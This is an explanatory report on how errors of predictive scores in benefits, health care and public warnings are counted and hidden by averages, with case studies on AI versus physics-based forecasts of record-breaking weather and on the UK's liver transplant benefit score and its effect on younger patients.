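# Automated predictions in essential services: falling error rates, rare cases and undue reliance on the output

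## What a predictive score is and how its errors are counted

A predictive score is a number or category, computed from data, that estimates how likely an outcome is or how large it will be. A benefits office may score each claim for the chance that the claimant is ineligible, and a hospital may score each patient for the chance of sepsis. A lender scores applicants for the chance of default. A weather service predicts tomorrow's highest temperature and issues a warning if the prediction is above a certain figure. In this report, the essential services are benefits, health care, credit, child protection and public warnings, because people depend on them and can seldom go elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act has its own legal list. Courts and employers also use such scores.

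Predictive scoring has spread unevenly. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes several working systems in *AI and the Future of Social Protection in OECD Countries*. Researchers and the local government in Los Angeles predict who is likely to become homeless for the first time, and a model in Denmark estimates each jobseeker's chance of staying unemployed for more than 26 weeks. A later OECD report on social security found that fraud detection was already in use but predictive analytics were "not yet commonplace".

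A new score often makes fewer errors than the method it replaces. The remaining errors still affect people, and finding out which people requires careful counting.

### From past cases to an action

Developers build a score from past cases whose outcomes are known, such as old claims that officials investigated. Each record contains facts about the claimant, such as earnings and household size, and whether the claimant was eligible. A statistical procedure finds the combination of facts that best reproduces the outcomes, and the developers test the result on records they had kept back. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) write the facts as X and the outcome as Y. The score estimates R(X) = P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of the outcome given the facts. The procedure can be a simple regression, which is a weighted sum of a few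 numbers, or something as elaborate as a large language model, but errors are counted the same way.

A predictive score is an estimate for people with similar records. In *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, asks organisations to mark such scores in their files as "statistically informed guesses" so that nobody mistakes them for facts. This guidance has been under review since the law changed in June 2025.

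A probability does nothing until someone attaches an action to it. The usual device is a threshold t: the office opens an enquiry if R(X) is above t and otherwise leaves the claim alone. A case that the system has marked for action in this way is a flag. Liu and colleagues give two origins for t. One is the budget. German safety inspectors, in an example from the OECD, can reach only 1% of companies, so a model ranks building sites by risk and the threshold falls wherever the inspectors run out. The other is a comparison of costs. Suppose that a needless enquiry costs £100, counting the claimant's trouble as well as the office's time, and that a missed ineligible claim costs £900. An enquiry into a claim with probability p of being ineligible is worth opening if p × 900 exceeds (1 − p) × 100, which means if p is above 10%. In general:

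t = cost of a needless action / (cost of a needless action + cost of a missed case)

Somebody has to decide how much weight to give the trouble a false alarm causes the claimant, and that depends on what the flag leads to. Discussing predictions of repeated domestic violence, the OECD expects more tolerance for false alarms if police use the score to rank incoming calls than if they use it for something more severe. An office that uses a score for a mild measure can therefore justify a lower threshold than one that uses the same score for a severe measure.

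In some services, the threshold alone determines the decision. Others send the output to a human reviewer, who may accept or reject it. Danish caseworkers see the jobseeker's score and keep full discretion. New Jersey judges must consider a risk score before deciding on pretrial release, but they may depart from it. If a reviewer accepts every output, the output is in effect the decision. But reviewers can also disregard the output. Liu and colleagues cite a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for matching jobseekers with programmes, which the caseworkers largely ignored.

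### One hundred thousand claims

Suppose an office receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are ineligible. The base rate, which is the share of all scored cases that have the predicted condition, is then 2%. The system flags 1,600 (80%) of the ineligible claims and misses the other 400. Those 400 are false negatives, cases that have the condition but are not flagged. The system also flags 4,900 (5%) of the 98,000 eligible claims. Those 4,900 are false positives, cases that are flagged but do not have the condition.

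So 6,500 people are flagged as suspect, 1,600 of them correctly. The hit rate, meaning the share of flags that are correct, is about 25%.

That seems low for a system that catches 80% of one group and wrongly flags only 5% of the other. The reason is that the 5% applies to a group 49 times as large. With b for the base rate, s for the share of ineligible claims caught and f for the share of eligible claims flagged:

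hit rate = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Halving the false positive rate f to 2.5% is a big technical improvement, but it still leaves 2,450 false positives among 4,050 flags. The hit rate is about 40%, so most of the people flagged are eligible. If the original system scores a batch in which 20% of claims are ineligible, it flags 16,000 claims correctly and 4,000 wrongly, a hit rate of 80%. A hit rate measured on a batch of suspicious claims is therefore a poor guide to the hit rate an office will get when it scores everyone.

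The error rate is the share of all cases that the system gets wrong. The original system makes 5,300 errors in 100,000 cases, or 5.3%, and the improved one makes 2,850. A system that flagged nobody would make only 2,000, so it would have the lowest error rate of the three without catching a single real case. The ICO illustrates the same problem with an inbox in which 90% of messages are spam. A filter that labels everything spam is 90% accurate but blocks every legitimate message. The ICO recommends looking separately at precision, its term for the hit rate, and recall, the share of real cases that the system catches.

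Liu and colleagues report an outside evaluation in which the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system, missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis while producing alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Random alerts on 18% of patients would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases, so the 33% the model caught is better than chance, though not by much. If 6 patients in 100 had sepsis (an assumed figure), about 2 of every 18 alerts would have been right. The OECD cites a figure of 97% accuracy for an English tool that predicts falls among people receiving home care. Without knowing how many of those people fall, a reader cannot tell whether the tool is excellent or mostly predicts that people will not fall.

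A threshold that balances the consequences of errors relies on calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A system is well calibrated if about 30% of the claims it gave a 30% chance of being ineligible turn out to be ineligible, and the same agreement holds at 5% and at 60%. A system that gave each of the 6,500 flagged claims above a 25% chance of being ineligible would be well calibrated on them, even though three in four are eligible. The harm comes when an official treats a flag as proof that a claim is ineligible.

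Good calibration is not enough by itself. If 2% of all claims are ineligible, giving every claim a score of 2% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which claims to check. A score can also be calibrated for a whole group but not for a smaller group within it. For example, 1,000 claims scored at 30% might include 900 from employees and 100 from self-employed people. If 290 of the employees' claims and 10 of the self-employed people's claims are ineligible, the total of 300 matches the score, but the score is three times too high for the self-employed.

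### What an average can hide

An edge case is a case with an unusual feature that the model's data or design represents poorly. Suppose a service handles 10,000 cases, 9,900 ordinary and 100 unusual, and replaces its old method with a new one.

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 9,900 ordinary cases | 990 (10%) | 396 (4%) |
| Errors in 100 unusual cases | 20 (20%) | 60 (60%) |
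| All errors | 1,010 (10.1%) | 456 (4.6%) |

In this invented example, total errors fall by more than half while errors on unusual cases triple. A better model can also improve on unusual cases. If the new method had erred on only 10 of them, it would have made 406 errors in all, and its overall error rate would have been 4.1% instead of 4.6%. The overall rate therefore barely distinguishes the two versions. Even if the new method got every unusual case wrong, total errors would still fall by more than half.

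An office that kept the old method for everybody to protect the hundred unusual cases would make 594 more errors on the rest. Using the new method for ordinary cases and the old one for unusual cases would be best, with 416 errors, but an office can do this only if it can tell beforehand which cases are which.

The old method was right about 80 of the unusual cases and the new one is right about 40, so the service now misjudges at least 40 people whom it used to judge correctly. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a paper on image recognition, uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Negative flips extend beyond the doubtful cases near the threshold and, in extreme instances, include cases about which the model had been confident.

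High average accuracy can hide a model's failure to predict certain outcomes. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care. One had led a team building software to mark school essays from one to six, and had tuned it to the accuracy measure most prominent in the research literature. The model that was more accurate by that measure gave twos, threes, fours and fives, but almost never a six. Some students rewrote an essay thirty or more times trying to get a six. The team switched to a measure that balanced accuracy with some chance of full marks.

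Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found differences in performance of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of images. Large subsets dominate the overall figure, and serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones, so the poor results may be for the diseases where errors do the most harm.

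Reporting errors separately for each group helps, but only for groups someone has thought of. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes a simulated test in which researchers added two artificial features to real images, then checked performance by only one of them. The check found a gap but missed a much larger one that came from the other feature. A program that searched for badly served groups without information about either feature did find it. This is encouraging, though artificial features may be easier to find than a real family's unusual circumstances.

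### Why a case is misjudged

Sometimes a model's training data contains too few cases like the one it is scoring. One data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues was building a model to identify clinic patients at risk of coeliac disease. The model predicted test results with good accuracy, but the data scientist then noticed that only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had test results, whereas the clinic meant to run the model on everyone. The data had no examples of the people the model was chiefly meant to find, and the team abandoned the project. Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the records used to test the model had the same gap as those used to train it.

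Adding more data, the natural remedy for scarcity, does not reliably improve accuracy. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) describes tests in which researchers added records from other hospitals to a hospital's own. At one hospital, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 58% to 83%. At another, it fell from 75% to 50%, probably because the groups were so small that a few patients could change the figure substantially.

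In other cases, the record lacks a fact needed to judge them correctly. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows the problem, although it used an automated calculation and not a predictive score. According to the OECD, the government matched benefit payments with annual income from the tax office and averaged the income over time. A yearly total does not show in which weeks a person earned the money, so someone who worked for half the year and honestly claimed benefits in the other half looks the same as someone who earned steadily and concealed it. More yearly totals would not distinguish the two, but a few payslips would. A reviewer has the best chance of improving on a score in such cases, because a reviewer can ask for the missing information.

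Sometimes a model accurately predicts the wrong thing. Its target variable, the measurable outcome it is built to predict, may differ from what the service cares about. Health systems want to find the patients in greatest need, but their databases record cost rather than need, so widely used tools predict cost, as Liu and colleagues describe. A sick person who rarely gets to see a doctor costs little, so a model with no error when measured against cost would still rank that person low.

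An error rate can fall because data scientists switched to a target that is easier to predict. Interviews by Guerdan and colleagues suggest how this happens. The data scientists they interviewed were firm about predictive performance, and one would not go ahead below a fixed cutoff, but they were more flexible about whether the target captured what they wanted to measure. One began with heart complications of diabetes, found them hard to predict, and switched to a measure of kidney function that was closely tied to the data already in hand. The purpose was to demonstrate a method, and the same person would have worried more about the switch in a clinic.

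*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that good predictions may not lead to good decisions, partly because the decision can change the outcome. For example, setting a higher bail amount because a score predicts reoffending can make reoffending more likely. Scores also usually rank people by how badly they would fare without help, rather than by how much they would benefit from it. Results in practice are mixed. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-guided advice raised graduation by 7 percentage points, and an observational study that found weak or no effects from Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts.

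### The person who sees the score

When the people running a service know its score will sometimes be wrong, they usually have a reviewer check it. An override is a reviewer's decision not to follow the score, and two habits can prevent overrides that are needed.

Automation bias is following an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. It includes both acting on wrong advice and overlooking a problem that the system failed to flag. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on software for examining tissue samples, describes a way to measure the first kind. People judge a case alone, then see incorrect advice, and researchers count how often a correct first judgement turns into a wrong one. This separates bias from lack of skill, since the person had already judged the case correctly.

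Automation complacency is checking an automated system less because it has usually been right. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) note in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that complacency means monitoring below some proper rate, and that shifting attention away from a highly reliable system may be quite rational. A fall in checking therefore doesn't show complacency until someone has specified how much checking was worthwhile.

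In the invented example, if a check always finds an error when there is one, a reviewer found an error in about one of every 10 cases checked under the old method and finds one in about every 22 under the new method. It is therefore sensible to check fewer cases overall. Among the unusual cases, however, the share of checks that find an error has risen from one in five to three in five. A reviewer who cuts back evenly saves time safely on the ordinary cases but also checks fewer of the unusual ones, where checking is now most useful.

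*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes this combination as a danger in hospitals. A usually reliable system predicts a low risk of cancer with high confidence in an unfamiliar case, and a busy clinician stops considering alternatives. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* treats it as known that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so that clinicians become less able to catch the remaining failures.

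It is unclear how far that holds across services. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, but it tied complacency to situations where other tasks compete for attention. Merritt and colleagues discuss one experiment in which the system's reliability affected people's complacency only when they had several tasks at once rather than one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

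Reviewers also learn where a system tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge outdated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) reports an experiment in which online workers made 150 decisions with an AI adviser. Halfway through, an update raised the adviser's accuracy from 80% to 85%. The workers and adviser together did worse than with the old version when the update introduced new kinds of error, and better when it didn't.

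When there are only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so a reviewer's overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them reverse wrong outputs. If a reviewer reversed 1,000 of the new method's 10,000 outputs at random, that would correct about 46 errors and create about 954. Among ordinary cases, 96% of outputs are right, so a reviewer needs strong evidence before overriding one. This is consistent with the long record of studies in which simple formulas did better than experts. Among the unusual cases, reversing every output without reading the file would cut the errors from 60 to 40, which is still twice as many as the old method made.

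The answer for any real service therefore depends on facts that its overall error rate does not show. The service needs to find out where the remaining errors lie and whether reviewers can recognise those cases before they know the outcome. It also needs to measure whether reviewers check less as the score becomes more accurate, and in which cases. When reviewers overrule the score, the service needs to know how often the score was right and whether the reviewer had a fact that the model lacked.

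## Weather forecasts: lower average error and record-breaking heat

Weather forecasts are easier to check than most predictions in essential services, because temperatures are recorded whether or not anyone issued a warning. A benefits office, by contrast, rarely learns whether the claims it didn't investigate were valid. AI models now make smaller errors on average than the physics-based models that weather services have relied on for decades. In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether that advantage holds in record-breaking weather, and much of the disagreement was about how to count errors.

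### Two kinds of model

A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, based on data from weather stations, satellites and aircraft. It then uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. The leading example is the High Resolution Forecast (HRES) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It serves 35 countries and, according to the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, needs supercomputers that can solve millions of equations several times a day.

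An AI weather model uses a neural network instead of the physical equations in traditional models. Developers train the network on decades of past weather until it reproduces how one state of the atmosphere follows another, and forecasters then apply it to current conditions. This takes much less computing power than solving the equations, as Tandon (2026) explains in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. But the training data include only past heatwaves, and the next one may be hotter than any of them.

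On most days, an error of a degree or two doesn't affect anyone's safety, but public warnings are for the few days when it does. *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, points out that warnings may come too late or not at all if a model systematically underestimates extremes. Yet a model that is wrong by 1°C on 364 days and by 6°C on the hottest day has an average error of only 1.01°C for the year.

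A model with a low average error can also fail to predict the conditions that make weather dangerous. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) scores heatwave forecasts on the daily minimum temperature as well as the maximum, because more people die when the nights are too hot for them to cool down. *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024) found that AI models lacked important variables for judging the health risk of a humid heatwave in 2023. On a substitute measure, the models underestimated the highest danger levels over Bangladesh.

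### Why the best single forecast leaves out the extreme

Developers trained many AI weather models to minimise squared error, the square of the gap between forecast and outcome. Although squaring gives large errors much more weight, this training pushes forecasts away from extremes and towards the average of the possible outcomes.

Suppose that tomorrow's temperature will be 36°C with probability 0.9 and 42°C with probability 0.1. The expected squared error of a single forecast x is

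0.9(x − 36)² + 0.1(x − 42)²

If there is a 90% chance of 36°C and a 10% chance of 42°C, the expected squared error is smallest for a forecast of the mean, 0.9 × 36 + 0.1 × 42 = 36.6°C, where it equals 3.24. A forecast of 36°C would score 3.6 and a forecast of 42°C would score 32.4. A model trained on this measure will therefore forecast 36.6°C every time it meets this situation and never 42°C, even if it has learned the odds perfectly. McGovern and colleagues note that smooth forecasts score better on such measures than forecasts that resemble real weather.

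Suppose the weather service issues heat warnings at 40°C, and missing a dangerous day does nineteen times as much harm as a needless warning. By the same calculation as before, the service should warn people when the chance of a dangerous day is above 5%. The chance here is 10%, so it should issue a warning. A forecaster who sees only the figure 36.6°C will not issue one, because it is below 40°C.

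Forecasters can estimate the probability of extreme heat with an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts for the same time, usually made from slightly different starting conditions. The share of forecasts that show an event is used as its probability. If five of fifty forecasts reach 42°C, the estimated probability of reaching that temperature is 10%.

### Records in 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared HRES with three AI models: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei Cloud and Fuxi from a team in Shanghai. Each of the four gives a single forecast.

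To find records, the researchers used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a global grid. For every land cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they found the highest temperature between 1979 and 2017, and they counted any higher value in the test year as a heat record. They did the same for cold and wind. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each cell and each time counts separately, so one large heatwave produces many records, and the number of independent tests is far smaller than these totals.

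Over all of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made). But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest for forecasts made in the last few days before the event.

The AI models' forecasts were also generally too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The AI models forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about the right number. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, whereas the equations in a physics-based model contain no such cap.

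A model that forecast 42°C every day would look very accurate if it were tested only on days that reached 42°C. This problem with testing only on days that turned out to be extreme is called the forecaster's dilemma. To address it, Zhang and colleagues also counted false alarms. When they set HRES and GraphCast to catch the same share of records, a larger share of HRES's record forecasts were right. HRES also did better in cases where both models had forecast a record. The results for 2018 showed the same pattern.

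The three AI models also tended to make mistakes on the same events, perhaps because their developers trained them on the same data. Agreement between two of them is therefore weaker evidence of a correct forecast than it seems.

### Comparing like with like

Replies to the earlier comparison came in June and October. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argued that it had compared an average with a single physical run. An AI model trained on squared error estimates the mean of all possible weather outcomes. The physical model, HRES, simulates one of those outcomes, so it can reach an extreme or overshoot it.

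In the invented example, the ideal average forecast of 36.6°C is 5.4°C too low on the days that reach 42°C. If the rare outcome were 46°C instead, the ideal forecast would be 37°C, which is 9°C too low on those days. The shortfall grows with the extreme even though nothing in the example limits what a model can represent. Growing underestimates are therefore to be expected from a good average forecast, and they do not establish that AI models cannot go beyond their training data.

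However, this argument does not fully explain why HRES did better. A physics-based run might show 42°C one day in ten, but no more often on days that reach 42°C than on other days. On the days that reach 42°C, it would be wrong by 6°C nine times out of ten. Its typical (root mean squared) error on those days would be 5.7°C, slightly worse than the average forecast's 5.4°C. To beat the average forecast on record days, a run must contain extra information about which days will be extreme, forecast too much heat in general, or benefit from the data that researchers treat as the truth.

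*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converted each single forecast from 2020 into probabilities, using the weather that had followed similar forecasts from the same model. For example, if forecasts of 36.6°C had preceded 42°C one time in ten, a forecast of 36.6°C would count as a 10% chance of 42°C. After this conversion, GraphCast did better than HRES on monthly records for temperature, wind, air pressure and rain at every lead time tested.

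Biegert and colleagues fitted the conversion from forecasts to probabilities to the same year that they scored, so this result shows how much an ideal interpreter could learn from a forecast. A working forecaster can fit the conversion only to past years. It would then give zero probability to any temperature above the highest in those years, making it useless for predicting a new record. Biegert and colleagues also describe a follow-up, written with Zhang, in which all the models had the same starting data and were scored against the same reference data. HRES contained the most information about records at short lead times but did not consistently lead at longer ones. The AI models' errors were mostly missed records, while those of HRES were mostly false alarms.

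Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles rather than single forecasts. They tested temperature forecasts up to five days ahead for land areas in 2022, using two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, and the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. They also included a statistically corrected version of the European ensemble, because weather services routinely adjust a raw ensemble for its past errors. They checked the forecasts against the HRES starting data, the European Centre's own best estimate of conditions at each moment.

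| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Records observed for each one forecast | Improvement in probability score for records |
|---|---|---|---|
| European, raw | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| European, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

The ranges in the first column cover different lead times, and the other two columns are for forecasts three days ahead. The probability score is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for a record, 0 for none). It covers every case, so it penalises false alarms as well as missed records.

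For about two in five records, no member of the raw European ensemble forecast a temperature as high as the one observed. London on 19 July 2022 was one such case. About four and a half days ahead, all the models gave similar forecasts. As the day approached, the European ensemble converged on temperatures that were too low, and every member was below the observed temperature at both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI ensembles, especially WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

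The raw ensemble's members were too similar to one another. A simple statistical adjustment for this brought the miss rate down to that of the AI models, which shows that the physics did not cause most of these misses. However, the corrected ensemble forecast too many records, about 100 for every 72 that occurred. The AI ensembles missed about as few records while forecasting close to the right number, and this is the best evidence in their favour.

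### What counts as a record

The size of the AI advantage depends heavily on which data researchers treat as the truth. The HRES starting data contain 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, the AI ensembles still did better on records at midday UTC, but the European ensemble gave better probabilities at midnight UTC.

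When compared with thermometer readings at 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles again did better than the European ensemble, but by a smaller margin. For 62–63% of station records, every member of the European ensemble forecast a temperature below the record. For the AI ensembles, the share was 50–52%. The forecasts may have been too low partly because they cover grid cells many kilometres wide, while a station measures the heat in one spot, as people experience it.

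Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, re-examined the single forecasts for 2020 against different reference data. On heat and cold records two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 was the reference, but HRES had the smallest errors when its own starting data were the reference. Zhang and colleagues had followed the usual practice of judging each model mainly against the data it starts from, and their check with a common reference used the HRES data. Their temperature result therefore seems to depend on the choice of reference. Their wind result is more reliable, because HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records whichever reference data Van Velthoven and colleagues used.

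The same team then examined forecasts far beyond the old record, where a cap should reduce accuracy most. They tested four AI ensembles on 2022 and measured how far each new record exceeded the old one in year-to-year standard deviations of the local maximum for that month. For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the European ensemble at the old record and 55–62% better at two standard deviations beyond it.

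This evidence against the idea of a cap is weaker than it looks. Only 28 heat cases, each a grid cell at one time, went that far beyond the record, and several may belong to the same heatwave. The European ensemble also forecast such extreme records more than eight times as often as they occurred, so an AI model could score much better just by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the European ensemble. For cold, by contrast, the AI ensembles did better on the extreme events that actually happened. For wind, the results varied by model, and one small AI ensemble did worse than the European one throughout.

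The raw European ensemble forecast too few heat records in one study and far too many extreme ones in the other. Both findings can be correct, because the studies checked the forecasts against different data and the records they examined differed in how extreme they were. Van Velthoven and colleagues warn that part of the AI models' advantage may come from a mismatch between the European model's climate and that of ERA5.

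Both October studies cover a single year. Wessel and colleagues tested only temperature, which varies smoothly and provides many cases, and they leave open whether AI models can forecast unprecedented cyclones or downpours. The European Centre has also increased the resolution of its ensemble since 2022. Dumé (2026) reports in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that Zhang's team suspects probabilistic AI models have similar limits and is now testing them as well.

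### What a forecaster would conclude

Two findings are well supported. Single AI forecasts trained on squared error are too mild on record-breaking days. Critics agree, though they regard this as a property of averages. For heat, AI ensembles do at least as well as the physics-based ensemble on most measures, and often better. The claim that AI models cannot forecast anything hotter than their training data remains unproven.

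People whose warnings depend on a single AI forecast are the most exposed to missed extremes. Biegert and colleagues describe a forecaster who sees a predicted temperature below the warning threshold and concludes that there will be no extreme. A forecaster who knows that similar forecasts have often preceded extreme heat can recognise the danger. But a forecast of 36.6°C looks the same whether that temperature is almost certain or there is a one-in-ten chance of 42°C. A forecaster would need an ensemble, a physics-based run or a record of the model's past errors to tell the two apart.

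The improvement in record-heat forecasts also varied by region. WeatherNext 2's probabilities were 31–32% better than the European ensemble's in Asia, but the gains were smallest in Africa and the southern hemisphere outside the tropics. WeatherGen was only 1–2% better in Australia. The statistical correction, though very effective overall, improved forecasts in Africa by only 2–3%.

Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who took no part in Zhang's study, told Tandon that some of the major forecasting centres already use AI models alongside physics-based ones. Most services normally base their forecasts on ensembles, according to Wessel and colleagues, and the final forecast also reflects statistical corrections, blends of several models and the judgement of meteorologists. None of these studies tested that whole process, so they do not show how many records the public would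 have heard about in advance.

Zhang and colleagues want services to keep running both kinds of model. The October results weaken one of their reasons, at least for heat. But most AI models still take their starting conditions from the physics-based system, so a service that switched it off would also lose the input to its AI forecasts.

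## Liver transplants: fewer deaths overall, misjudged patients

Since 2018, the UK has ranked most adults waiting for a liver using a prediction that compares each patient's survival with a transplant and without one. Doctors can't check this prediction the way a forecaster checks yesterday's forecast against a thermometer, because only one of the two outcomes ever happens.

Fewer patients died on the waiting list in the two years after the new ranking took effect. But it put many young adults low on the list, and for about three years patients with cancer rarely received a liver under it.

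### From local lists to a national score

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates donated organs in the UK, used to offer livers to transplant centres by geographic zone. Each centre then ranked its own patients by estimated need, usually measured with the UK End-stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), a fairly simple formula based on a few blood markers. On 20 March 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme replaced this arrangement with a single UK list and a new formula, the Transplant Benefit Score.

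The British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025), a patient charity's guide to the scheme, describes three goals that officials considered. Ranking by need puts the sickest patients first, and ranking by utility puts first those who would live longest after a transplant. Officials chose the third goal, benefit, which puts first the patients who would gain the most days of life from a transplant.

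The score is the difference between two predictions:

Transplant Benefit Score = predicted days alive with this liver − predicted days alive without a transplant, both within the next five years

Five years is 1,826 days. If a patient would live for an average of 300 of them without a transplant and 1,600 with this liver, the score is 1,300. More exactly, statistical models estimate the probability that the patient is still alive on day t, with the transplant, S₁(t), and without it, S₀(t). The score adds up the daily differences:

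score = Σ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)], for t from 1 to 1,826

The UK's liver matching algorithm scores patients using 28 donor and patient variables, according to *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues. These include the donor's age and the patient's latest test results, so a patient's score differs from one liver to the next. NHS Blood and Transplant offers each liver to the patient with the highest score for it. If that patient's doctors turn it down, the next patient gets the offer.

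The score applies only to livers from donors who died after a brain injury, about half of all donated livers according to the British Liver Trust. When a donor died because the heart stopped, the liver goes to the nearest transplant centre, and the doctors there choose the recipient. Children, people with sudden liver failure and people who need several organs are on separate lists. Surgeons can split some livers, and under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), centres with children and small adults on their lists get the first offer of the left lobe. Adults with certain less common conditions are ranked by waiting time, and a random draw assigns about 10% of non-urgent offers to this group.

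### Deaths on the waiting list

In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain how the scheme's developers chose the score. The developers built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated, for a separate group of past patients, who would have received each liver under the first model alone, the second alone, and the two combined. They compared deaths and years of life under each ranking with what had happened, and the combined score gave the best results.

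In its first two years, the scheme offered 68% of livers from donors with brain death through the score. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly compared with the years before. Survival from joining the list improved, and survival after a transplant did not worsen.

Later figures are less impressive. In the years before the scheme, 10–11% of non-urgent adult patients died or became too ill for the list within a year of joining it, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025). Since then, the share has ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year.

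However, fewer livers have been available under the scheme. About 1,170 people a year joined the list both before and after the change. Surgeons carried out 1,017 transplants in the year before the change and an average of about 880 a year in the seven and a half years after it, a period that includes the pandemic. With 13% fewer transplants, one would expect more deaths if nothing else had changed.

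The score's contribution to the early improvement is harder to determine because NHS Blood and Transplant introduced the new formula and the national list on the same day. Even under the old formula, a national list would send a liver from a zone with only moderately ill patients to a dying patient in another zone. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the gains came from better estimates of need, from the national list, or from both. The simulations cannot separate these effects because they compared the new rankings with the entire old system, including its zones. To isolate the effect of the score, researchers would need to compare it with UKELD, using a national list for both.

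### Why younger patients score low

In 2024, researchers modelled the Transplant Benefit Score for patients whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002, filling gaps in the records with representative artificial data. Patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25–49 were equally ill by the standard measures, with a median UKELD of 56 in both groups, but their scores were very different.

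| Median prediction, within five years | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Second row minus first | 1,336 | 712 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

(The last two rows differ slightly because the median of a set of differences is not the difference between the medians.)

The younger group's predicted benefit is about half the older group's. Almost all of that gap comes from the first row, where the groups are 598 days apart. After a transplant they are only 26 days apart, with the older group ahead. A 30-year-old may live for decades with a new liver, but the calculation counts only the first five years. Since about 85% of transplant patients survive that long, predicted survival after a transplant is close to four and a half years for nearly everyone.

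The limit also caps the younger patient's score. Even if a transplant guaranteed survival for the full five years, a patient predicted to live 861 days without one could score no more than 1,826 − 861 = 965. The median older patient scores 1,317. In the modelling, some older patients scored high enough to make an offer likely even though their UKELD was below 49, the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to score that high.

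Much depends on the length of the window. For example, suppose an older patient would live 1 more year without a transplant and 15 with one, and a younger patient would live 3 more years without a transplant and 35 with one.

| Years counted | Older patient's gain | Younger patient's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 20 | 14 | 17 |
| Whole life | 14 | 32 |

Over a whole life, the younger patient gains more than twice as much, but the five-year score ranks the older patient first by two to one. Doubling the window to ten years would narrow the ratio but not change the order. The order reverses only when the window is longer than 17 years. Survival within five years is a poor target variable for this scheme, which was meant to maximise years of life, however accurate the model's predictions are.

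In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group quoted by Narayanan and colleagues warned officials that a five-year cap would understate how much younger patients gain. The group added that long waits particularly damage young people's careers and chances of having a family. An NHS Blood and Transplant working-group paper from 2019 also warned that the new scheme might disadvantage some groups of patients.

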